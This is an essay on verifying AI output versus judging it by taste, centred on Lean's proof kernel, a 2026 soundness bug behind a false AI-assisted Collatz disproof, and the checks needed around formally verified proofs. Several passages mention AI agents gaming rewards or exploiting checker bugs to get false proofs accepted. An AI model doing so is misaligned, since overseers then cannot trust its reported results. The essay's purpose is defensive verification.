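# Proof Checkers and Taste: Which AI Work Can Be Verified and Which Must Be Judged

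## Checking an answer and judging its quality

Verification means establishing that a piece of work meets a stated standard, for example that a sum is correct, that a program does what its buyer ordered, or that a proof proves its theorem. People also judge work by standards that nobody has managed to state, as when an editor picks one story out of a pile or a professor tells a student that an idea is worth a year's effort. AI systems produce both kinds of work, and anyone who trains or uses them needs a way to separate good output from bad. A computer program can do this for some of the output. The rest has to be judged by people, or by a machine that predicts their opinions.

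A single request can require both checking and judging. Suppose a mathematician asks an AI system to prove a theorem and explain the proof well. If the system writes the proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, a small component of that software called the kernel checks every step and accepts or rejects the proof, regardless of who or what wrote it. No comparable check exists for the explanation. An explanation can be accurate in every line without showing the reader why the theorem is true, while one that skips half the steps can make the idea obvious. A colleague can usually judge an explanation after reading a page or two, but another colleague may disagree.

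A verifier is any procedure that takes a piece of work and returns accept or reject. Lean's kernel is one, and so is a teacher with an answer key. A verifier is sound if it never accepts wrong work, and complete if it accepts all correct work submitted in the required form. Neither property is enough on its own, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Rejecting a correct proof written in English doesn't make Lean's kernel incomplete, because the proof isn't in the required form.

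Outside mathematics, designers mostly settle for checkers that are close to sound and complete. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) advises people writing tasks for Terminal Bench, a test of AI agents that work at a computer's command line, to use checking programs that are nearly certain both to catch errors and to pass correct solutions. Completeness tends to fail when a task writer bases the tests on one solution, so that they look for a particular software library and reject a program that gets the right result without it. Soundness fails when an agent finds a way to collect the reward without doing the task.

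Bercovich also offers a rough test of whether a task is precise enough to check. Two experts each write a verifier from the task description, and if the description is good, anything that passes one verifier will pass the other. "Prove this theorem" does well on this test, while "explain it well" does badly. Bercovich rejects tasks such as "make this game more fun" because their grading is subjective.

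The colleague is making a taste-based judgement of the explanation. This is a verdict on quality that rests on a person's trained response to the work, with no agreed rule from which an outsider could derive it. Such verdicts need not be arbitrary, because someone who has read a thousand proofs responds to the next one differently from a beginner, and may respond much as other experts do.

The last term, scalable oversight, covers the methods people use to supervise AI work that they could not reliably evaluate unaided. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading alone how the code will run, or whether it will run at all.

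### Four questions inside the word "verifiable"

A task can be hard to verify for several separate reasons, although writers on AI often treat "verifiable" as one property that a task has or lacks. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026), a paper on getting better answers by using more computation when a model answers, describes tasks that lack this property as slow and expensive to evaluate, without a reference solution, and with correctness that is undefined or subjective. These problems don't always occur together. A drug trial is slow and expensive, but whether the patients lived isn't subjective, while a joke can be judged in a few seconds even though it has no reference solution.

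Asking whether work is "verifiable" involves at least four questions: whether there is a fact to be right about, whether a machine can decide it, how much effort a human verdict takes, and whether competent judges agree. Six familiar kinds of work each have a different set of answers.

| Work | Is there a fact to be right about? | Can a machine decide it? | What does a human verdict cost? | Do competent judges agree? |
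|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Sudoku solution | Yes | Yes, instantly | A minute or two | Yes |
| A formal proof | Yes | Yes, usually fast | A great deal, if a person must follow every step | Yes |
| A proof in prose | Yes | Not until someone translates it into a formal language | Hours to months of an expert's time | Usually, in the end |
| A joke (is it funny?) | Only about how people respond | No, though a model can predict the response | Seconds | In part |
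| A novel (is it good?) | Critics and philosophers differ | No | Hours of reading | In part |
| A ten-year forecast | Yes, in the future | Only when the date comes, and only if the wording is exact | A ten-year wait, then minutes | Often not beforehand; nearly always afterwards |

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) defines a task as fully verifiable when H(Y|X) = 0, where X is the request, Y is the correct response, and H(Y|X) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. At zero, the request determines the answer, though the paper cautions that it may be an answer no computer can work out in a reasonable time. In the second class, "ideally verifiable" tasks, some further context would determine the answer, and a checker that has this context can confirm a response even when finding one is hard. Tasks in the third class have no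 efficient verifier.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. Checking a written proof, however, is mechanical. A machine can therefore confirm that a conjecture is true once it has a proof, but it may give no answer before then.

The economist Tom Cunningham gives the most useful list of how much effort people need to judge different kinds of work in *LLM verification* (2025). People can easily judge how an image looks, whether a joke is funny, whether a completed Sudoku or a formalised proof is correct, and whether code passes a particular test. They need much more effort to judge whether a human-written proof is sound, how good an academic paper is, and whether code fulfils its specification, the precise statement of what the code must do.

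The joke and the formalised proof are both easy to check, but for opposite reasons. A person can judge the joke in seconds but might need weeks to check a long formal proof, which a proof checker can verify in a fraction of the time. No checker can verify that a joke is funny. A model can learn to predict laughter, perhaps very well, but its predictions are right only if people actually laugh. A judgment of taste can therefore be impossible to hand over to a machine even when it takes a person seconds, while tedious checking can be the easiest work to hand over.

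Cunningham links how hard a property is to verify to where its ground truth lies. He calls a property internal if its ground truth is human judgement, and considers it easy to verify. An external property has its ground truth in the world and is hard to verify. This fits the image and the medical treatment, but it fits the novel poorly. Even if a novel's quality is a matter of human response, reading 100,000 words at 250 words a minute takes nearly seven hours. Sudoku is also a poor fit, because the validity of a solution doesn't depend on human judgement, yet checking it takes almost no effort.

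The effort needed to check an answer also varies within a single task. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a study of how language models give way when users push wrong answers at them, uses logic puzzles that ask, for example, which pet the Dane owns. To reject the claim that the Dane owns the dog, a solver must find a set of clues that cannot all hold if the claim is true. The study measures the effort of verification by the size of the smallest such set. One clue may be enough to rule out one wrong answer, while ruling out another answer to the same puzzle may require combining several. Similarly, a referee checking a proof can spot a division by zero at a glance but may need a month to find the error in a lemma that fails only in a case needed forty pages later.

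Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that, across whole economies, the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, which would leave a growing amount of output that people cannot afford to check. Their theoretical model describes how this could happen but does not measure the gap between the two costs.

Agreement among judges depends a good deal on how their verdicts are collected. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement on which of two proposals was better was 53% before discussion, close to chance. After discussion, it was 68% among verdicts in which the researchers reported strong confidence. It reached 77% on a final set of 92 pairs of proposals, whose scores also had to differ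 by at least two points on a five-point scale. Some of the early disagreement came from misread proposals. Some was about whether a technique would work, and discussion did not always resolve it.

Judges can all agree and still be wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light and that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted. Disagreement, likewise, doesn't show that a question has no correct answer. Two forecasters can disagree about the population of Japan in 2036, which is a matter of fact.

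Cunningham expects more documents to arrive with a checklist that several language models have ticked. His example has boxes for accurate facts, logical consistency, a novel central idea and readable prose. It helps to separate checking correctness from judging quality here, because the ticks look alike but a factual claim can be false whatever readers think, while readability depends on readers. The models can also make mistakes. Bercovich reports that an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade, faulted a task's instructions because a test assumed a person to be less than three metres tall.

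### Ways for work to be hard to verify

Tasks that are hard to verify all lack an easy way to check the answer, but they have little else in common. The most obvious reason a task is hard to verify is that checking it takes a lot of time or expertise. A long proof in prose needs expert referees, and an essay full of factual claims can take longer to check than to write. Whether such work is correct is a question of fact that someone could settle, and more money or better tools would help.

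Delay can also make an answer hard to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but years to test on a population. A ten-year forecast is the clearest example, because no amount of money lets anyone check it before the ten years are up, though the forecaster can build a record in the meantime by making predictions for next month. Readers can judge a strategy memo on the day they receive it, but they will be better placed to do so six months later.

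Some checks are dangerous to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note to colleagues at AISI, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a drug to patients tests it directly, but a patient may die if the drug fails. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the results may not match what happens in a body. The note is about research meant to make very powerful AI systems safe, where the direct test would be to build such a system and see whether it causes a catastrophe.

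Checking whether a program passes a given test takes one run on one machine, but a specification usually covers every input the program might ever receive, and for most programs nobody can try them all. This is why Cunningham can class passing a test as easy to check and fulfilling a specification as hard to check. The problem is worse if somebody has a reason to hide a fault in the inputs that the tests miss.

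For some work, nobody can write down the criterion. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks crisp when they have clear criteria and experts reliably agree on the answers, and fuzzy when it is harder to specify what makes an output good and reasonable experts may differ. They consider separately how hard a task is to supervise. Recognizing a bus in a photograph is fuzzy by their definition, because the criterion is hard to spell out, but it is easy to supervise because almost anyone can do it. They also put writing in this group because, they say, people can give a reliable training signal for it. That seems right for a clear business letter, but it is much more doubtful for a novel.

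They worry about fuzzy work on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their main example is deciding from many experiments whether an AI system is safe to deploy. The experiments share assumptions and the reviewers share biases, so a larger panel may repeat the same error with more confidence. Flawed judgement, rather than expense or delay, is the obstacle here, and it is the one scalable oversight has to deal with. Judgements of taste are difficult for another reason, since it may be unclear what even an unbiased judge would be getting right.

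### Wei's verifier's law

These distinctions matter for training because AI systems improve fastest where checking is easy. Wei starts from the premise that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku, for example, can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and the bison diet is harder to check than to propose. How far evaluation is easier than generation in general is disputed. Preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, a marker can check the final answer to a competition problem at a glance, and a good set of test cases makes code quicker to check.

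From this Wei drew, in 2025, what he calls verifier's law: the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and he calls the one "proportional" to the other. He adds a prediction, that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. By verifiable he means five things:

- everyone agrees what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
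- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
- it is easy to rank solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. If a program computes the score (a verifiable reward), the model can learn from a huge number of attempts. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and keeps improving on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of unit size. Any proposed packing is quick to check and easy to rank against the others.

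The law is better read as a rule of thumb than as a literal proportion, because neither of the quantities it relates has a unit. Wei supports it by pointing out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That weakens the evidence, because it leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. The proposed mechanism is a better reason to believe the law than the benchmark record is.

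The first item on Wei's list, "objective truth," also combines two of the four questions, because he explains it as everyone agreeing. In training, the difference between truth and agreement can go unnoticed for a long time, because judges who all make the same mistake give as consistent a signal as judges who are all correct. Only the fourth condition, that the check should track real quality, rules out such shared mistakes, and someone has to know the real quality to tell whether that condition is met.

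Andrej Karpathy reaches a similar view in *Verifiability* by looking at the history of computing. Older software automated tasks that a programmer could specify, whereas neural networks automate tasks whose results can be verified. For Karpathy, a verifiable task is one that a system can start afresh, attempt many times in practice, and have each attempt rewarded automatically. He expects AI to improve quickly at mathematics and code, which meet these conditions, and more slowly at creative and strategic work.

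His examples of verifiable things include the amount of time people spend watching videos, along with mathematics and code. A platform can count those minutes exactly and train a system to increase them, but the count doesn't measure whether the videos were any good. A program could likewise score the mathematician's explanation by its length, or by how well readers do on a quiz afterwards, and a model could become excellent at either. Someone would still have to read the result to find out whether it explained the theorem well.

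## How a proof checker decides

A proof checker directly computes what people want to know: whether a proof proves a given formal statement, which is a theorem written in a proof assistant's own language. Leonardo de Moura introduced the proof assistant Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft, and it is now the most popular one among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Lean's kernel uses the same short procedure to check every one of the nearly 300,000 theorems in mathlib, Lean's library of formal mathematics.

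### Statements as types, proofs as terms

Programming languages sort values into types. The number 3 has the type "natural number" and the word "cat" has the type "string", so a type checker can reject code that takes the square root of "cat" before the code runs. Lean uses types in the same way for mathematics. Every statement is a type, and the values of that type are the statement's proofs. Proving a theorem means writing an expression, or term, whose type is the theorem. Lean therefore needs no separate language for proofs, as the official tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, explains in its chapter *Propositions and Proofs*.

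Under this scheme a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. A proof of "A and B" is a pair, with a proof of A on the left and a proof of B on the right. That is enough to read a complete theorem:

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". The statement is that, for any propositions P and Q, if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold. The proof comes after the `:=`. It is a function that takes a pair, `h`, and returns the two halves in the opposite order. The kernel decides as follows:

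1. It confirms that `P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P` is a well-formed statement.
2. It takes `h` to be an arbitrary proof of `P ∧ Q`, since that is what the function receives.
3. It looks up the definition of "and", which gives `h.right` the type `Q` and `h.left` the type `P`.
4. It works out that a pair with a proof of `Q` on the left and a proof of `P` on the right has the type `Q ∧ P`.
5. It concludes that the whole function has the type `P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P`.
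6. It compares this type with the statement. They match, so it accepts the proof.

The kernel can check this proof without any information about what P and Q mean or whether either is true. If the author had forgotten to swap the halves and written `⟨h.left, h.right⟩`, the function would have had the type `P ∧ Q → P ∧ Q`. It would be a valid proof of that less interesting theorem, but Lean would reject it as a proof of `P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P`. A rejection doesn't mean that the statement is false, since another term may still prove it.

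The comparison in the last step can require computation. Lean treats two expressions as the same if working them out gives the same result, so a proof that 4 = 4 also proves that 2 + 2 = 4 once the kernel does the addition.

Chris Bailey's book *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes how the kernel checks a whole file. The kernel takes the declarations one at a time and checks that each has a new name and a well-formed type. For a theorem, it then infers the type of the proof and compares it with the statement, as above. A proof can cite earlier theorems and can also use axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Three axioms are standard.

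The kernel also has to check definitions of new data types, because a badly formed one could introduce a contradiction. Most of these types are inductive, which means an author defines them by listing the ways to build their values. A natural number, for instance, is either zero or the successor of a natural number.

### Keeping the search outside the trusted part

Few people write long proofs as terms. Programs called tactics can build the terms instead. For the theorem above, an author could write `by tauto`, which calls a mathlib tactic that searches for proofs of simple logical statements. An author can also give tactics step by step, and lecture notes from a VIASM mini-course in Hanoi (2026) show that this can produce exactly the term a person would write by hand.

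A tactic may run to thousands of lines and contain many mistakes. The kernel checks only the term it produces, so a faulty tactic can waste the author's time but can't get a false theorem accepted. Lean's official manual, the Lean Language Reference, makes the same point about bugs in tactics. The point also applies to the elaborator, the part of Lean that fills in details the author left out, such as the type of `h`. An AI system that writes Lean is another source of terms, and the kernel can check them without anyone understanding how the system found them.

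This arrangement satisfies the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. Paulson's *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) quotes Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk's definition, under which a proof assistant meets the criterion if a small program can check its proofs independently. The system may use any method, however complicated, to find a proof, as long as it writes the proof out in full in a simple language. Someone who distrusts the system can then write their own checker, which Bailey says is more than an afternoon's project but well within reach of an amateur.

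Storing proofs can take a lot of memory. In 1972 the computer scientist Robin Milner had a proof assistant at Stanford whose proofs kept filling up the memory of a machine that could address little more than one megabyte. For its successor at Edinburgh, LCF, he found a way to avoid storing proofs. He made "theorem" an abstract type, which means that a program can create a theorem only by calling one of a fixed set of functions, each corresponding to an axiom or a rule of inference. Anything of type "theorem" must therefore have come from the axioms by legitimate steps, even though the system keeps no record of those steps. Paulson compares the method to a lecturer with a small blackboard who wipes off the early parts of a proof to make room for the later ones.

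Milner's design also keeps the search outside the trusted part, since a tactic can only combine the permitted functions. However, an outsider has nothing to recheck and must trust the program that contains those functions. Proof assistants such as Isabelle, which Paulson created, follow Milner, while Lean keeps the proof terms. Neither design guarantees soundness. Peano Lab's teaching text *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* warns that a mistake in one of the trusted functions would undermine Milner's design, and a mistake in the checker would undermine Lean's.

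### Why the author stops mattering

Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. A sound checker would have rejected a wrong proof of either theorem, so accepting them as true doesn't depend on trusting the authors, even if a reader might reasonably trust the slower ones more.

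Soundness also makes an unreliable author useful. Suppose an AI system proves a theorem correctly on 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 500 attempts all fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. A sound and complete checker will therefore find a correct proof among them about 99.3% of the time, and every proof it accepts will be correct.

Suppose a judge replaced the checker and passed every correct proof, but also 5% of the wrong ones. On average, 500 attempts contain 5 correct proofs and 495 wrong ones, so the judge would accept the 5 correct proofs and about 25 wrong ones. Only about 17% of the accepted proofs would be correct, and someone would still have to find out which.

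| Check applied to 500 attempts | Correct proofs accepted, on average | Wrong proofs accepted, on average | Share of accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Sound, but passes only half of the correct proofs | 2.5 | 0 | 100% |
| Passes every correct proof and 5% of wrong ones | 5 | About 25 | About 17% |
| Two such judges who must both approve, with unrelated mistakes | 5 | About 1 | About 80% |

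Losing completeness does less harm than losing soundness. With 500 attempts, a sound checker that misses half of the correct proofs still finds at least one about 92% of the time, and a few hundred more attempts make up most of the shortfall. More attempts don't help the fallible judge, who accepts more wrong proofs along with more correct ones.

The gap between the checker and the judge widens on harder problems. If only one attempt in a thousand is correct, someone with a sound checker needs about 4,600 attempts for a 99% chance of success, which takes a lot of computation but is possible. At that rate, only about 2% of the attempts the judge accepts are correct.

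The last row of the table shows why a second opinion is appealing, but a second judge helps this much only if the two judges' mistakes are unrelated.

### The Collatz "disproof" of July 2026

All of this depends on the kernel being sound, and in the summer of 2026 Lean's kernel was not. According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker that Bailey had written in another programming language, Rust.

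The disproof of the Collatz conjecture was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) reports that on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a proposition that should have no proof. Every statement follows from `False`, so anyone with a proof of it can prove anything, including the negation of a well-known conjecture like Collatz.

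The kernel mishandled nested inductive types, in which the type being defined appears inside another type, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. In some of these definitions, it did not type-check one part. Nanoda did check that part but had an unrelated bug, and the proof passed both checkers because it used both bugs. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. Nanoda's author had fixed its bug a week before that report, so the second failure happened only because the copy of Nanoda was out of date.

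It is still unclear how one proof came to exploit two unrelated bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops it, suggested that strong models can now find bugs like the one in the kernel.

Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the bug, because the elaborator would have rejected the faulty definition. The author had to send the definition straight to the kernel. Some people proposed closing that route. De Moura calls this misguided because the design treats the elaborator as untrusted, so soundness can't depend on it and the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself. Even with that route closed, an attacker could bypass the elaborator by writing Lean's compiled files directly.

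Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, drew a harsher lesson, that Lean's kernel contains too much, though he admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. Set theory and simple type theory start from a few principles, from which users can construct inductive types and recursive functions. A mistake in such a construction can't produce a contradiction, because it lies outside the kernel. Lean builds inductive types into the kernel, which is where the bug was. For people who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, which have much smaller foundations, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

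He also thinks storing proofs for independent checking wastes memory. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

De Moura thinks the same episode supports independent checking, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs, one of which already had a fix. He also has newer evidence from after the Collatz episode, when Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. They found several more programming mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them. Paulson had said two days earlier that he knew of no such cases. Because these cases came from a deliberate search, they show that a second checker can stop a false proof but not how often it would need to.

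Paulson's objection to the kernel's size is stronger. Breitner had no serious doubts about the theory of nested types, but he concedes that implementing it involves complicated bookkeeping, where mistakes were more likely. In August he published a tool that rebuilds Lean's inductive types from five very basic ones, with proofs that the results behave as they should. This is close to the approach Paulson had in mind. De Moura reports that Lean's developers are also reworking the kernel and developing simpler ones.

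### Kernels with proofs of their own

Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes a reimplementation of the kernel in Lean itself, explains why testing alone is a poor way to find soundness bugs. These bugs are rare and tend to occur where the developer never thought anything could go wrong, and so never wrote a test. A second implementation helps find them if its author made different mistakes.

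Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, runs each checker on a collection of valid and invalid proofs and ranks the checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept. It had five separate checkers in February 2026, according to a post by Breitner in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), and 36 by late November, including one in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX. The official kernel gave the right answer on all 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs, while nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one invalid proof. The fastest checked all of mathlib in about a minute of processor time, compared with 34 minutes for the official kernel.

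A perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the invalid proofs represent mistakes that somebody has already thought of. The Collatz exploit was added to the collection only after it had worked. The checkers are also less independent than their number suggests. The arena's page on lean4lean, Carneiro's checker, describes it as derived directly from the official kernel and likely to share some of its bugs. It did share the bug behind the Collatz disproof.

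The alternative is to prove that a checker is sound. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes starting with a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory, so that a user could trust each accepted proof without trusting the checker as a whole. It handled a sizeable part of mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and he gave it up after a few weeks.

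His next checker, con-leche, needs a justification only once. It is a Lean kernel written in Lean, with a proof that every collection of definitions and theorems it accepts has a model in set theory. A model assigns each type a set and each term a member of its type's set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, and a proof of `False` would have to be a member of that set, so con-leche can't accept one. Anthropic's Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche was one of the tools people used when they rushed to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

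Verification did not make con-leche slow. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche checks mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel. It does give up some completeness, declining nine of the 247 tests in the arena, but it answered the rest correctly.

The proof covers con-leche's checking algorithm, but a computer runs a compiled version, and the compiler could introduce an error. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, then proved that it follows the same algorithm using Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean. Rust's compiler is unlikely to have exactly the same bug as Lean's, so if a compiler bug made one program accept a false proof, the other would probably reject it. Since October 2026, Lean has included con-leche, con-ron,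 nanoda and lean4lean, and one command checks a proof with all four and the official kernel.

The precaution is partly against AI systems that might cheat. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. Breitner regards the danger as theoretical so far. He wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. This is one developer's experience, and an exploit that fooled every checker would look like an ordinary success. But he is well placed to notice exploits that don't fool every checker, and rechecking takes so little effort that users need not first settle whether the danger is real.

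### What users still have to trust

Con-leche's proof assumes that the set theory behind its model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Few mathematicians will find this one hard to accept. Hales points to a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that standard set theory can be translated into the kind of type theory Lean uses, and that a version of that type theory can be translated back into set theory extended with inaccessible cardinals, which are very large infinite sets. Anyone who trusts that slightly extended set theory has little reason to distrust Lean's logic.

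There is also a circularity, since the official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. A bug in the official kernel could in principle have let a bad proof through, but only if this proof relied on the bug. Other checkers can also examine the same file. The arena includes con-leche among its valid test cases, and nanoda accepts it too.

The remaining assumptions are about software and machines. Bailey's book lists the compiler, the library for arithmetic on very large numbers, the operating system and the hardware, and even mentions cosmic rays that might corrupt the output. Some of these assumptions have failed. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits got Lean to show its marks of approval beside a nonsensical proof. The firm exploited a fault in a low-level function for cutting up text, which is outside the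 kernel's logic. Lean's developers have since fixed the fault. Running several checkers written in different languages reduces this kind of risk, but nothing removes it.

Size is becoming a practical limit on rechecking. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, but the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million, another recent project has over 50 million, and some people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. De Moura says the current method of handing proofs to external checkers doesn't scale that far. His team is working on more compact files and on checkers that recheck only what has changed. Until these are ready, the largest AI-written proofs will be the hardest to check with several independent kernels.

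Even when every kernel accepts the proof, this shows only that the formal statement is provable. People still have to check whether that statement is the theorem its author had in mind.

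## What people must check around a verified proof

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out the remaining checks in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from November. Anyone who reads that Lean has checked a theorem, he argues, should first ask four questions about the code, particularly if an AI wrote it:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem as mathematicians understand it?
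2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in the kernel?

Software does most of the checking for compilation, matching statements and kernel bugs, but a person who knows both Lean and the mathematics has to decide whether the formal statement is the right one.

Someone who formalises a theorem by hand has to understand the statement to type it. Autoformalisation, in which an AI translates ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language, can produce a formal statement that nobody has read. Hales describes autoformalisation as a practical reality since 2026. In September 2025, the company Math Inc. still had to guide its AI whenever it got stuck on the prime number theorem. By March 2026, it had autoformalised the solution to the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions. The result was about 500,000 lines long, which were later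 pruned to about 200,000.

### Matching the formal statement to the theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard offers this as a Lean version:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all" and ℕ stands for the natural numbers. The line is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, then 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0 fixes the statement.

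Lean compiles the faulty version because a false statement can still be well-formed. But a sound kernel will never accept a proof of it, so anyone who tried to prove it would discover the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author had also typed the condition n < 3 by accident. No n is both at least 3 and less than 3, so the statement would be true simply because it covers no cases. An AI could prove it in a line or two, and every kernel would rightly accept the proof.

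A mathematician who knows Lean would spot the zero in Buzzard's example at once. Other statements are far longer, because mathlib doesn't yet define all the objects they mention. For example, finite groups are mathematical structures that describe symmetry, and the classification of finite simple groups lists their building blocks, which are several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification, built on an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. The file with the formal statement imports more than 250,000 lines of that library. About 5,600 of those lines are crucial to the statement's meaning because they contain the relevant definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully.

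He thinks that by far the best evidence for the formal statement is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable for some errors. If the library had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the classification would be false and nobody could prove it. But a proof wouldn't reveal a definition that lets in too much. If one entry on the list accidentally covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial, and only a person who read the definitions would find out. A conjecture has no proof, so it lacks even this indirect support. In November, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of mathlib.

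Sometimes a company publishes Lean code that doesn't contain the theorem in question. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released a large collection of results from an unreleased model, along with Lean formalisations of many of the proofs. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, a result Buzzard considers impressive but not the conjecture itself. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that some of the formalisations were unfinished when it published them.

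The published counts for this release measure different things. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems, or nearly two papers per problem. Buzzard reports that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, or about 325 papers, which is more than his count of 290 theorems. Several papers may share a theorem, and the date of a count also matters because OpenAI has said that it will keep adding formalisations. On any of these figures, more than half of the papers had no Lean code. OpenAI acknowledged in the repository's README that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). By mid-November it had withdrawn three papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

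Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%, but noted in October that nobody had yet confirmed the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later Buzzard wrote that many of the papers had still not been checked against all four questions, though he had no reason to think they would fail.

The amount people must read varies widely within the same release. One striking result is that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, which, as Leech and colleagues observe, leaves little room for rigging. A number theorist could read it in one short sitting, but nobody could do that with the classification.

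Overstatement also happens on a small scale, without any frontier model or famous problem. Prompted by Buzzard's post, Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies the four questions to the anonymous site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages overstated what the files proved.

### Compiling the code and comparing statements

Compiling a short proof file is a formality, but compiling a very long one can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also put the code in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, because Lean files can run arbitrary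 code during compilation and an AI-written one could in theory delete everything on the disk.

Lean code that compiles today may not compile next year, because the language changes. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files no longer compiled under the newest release.

After compiling the code, a person still has to establish that the theorem it proves is the one in the statement they read. Names are no guarantee, since a Lean file can define its own terms. These two lines compile:

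```lean
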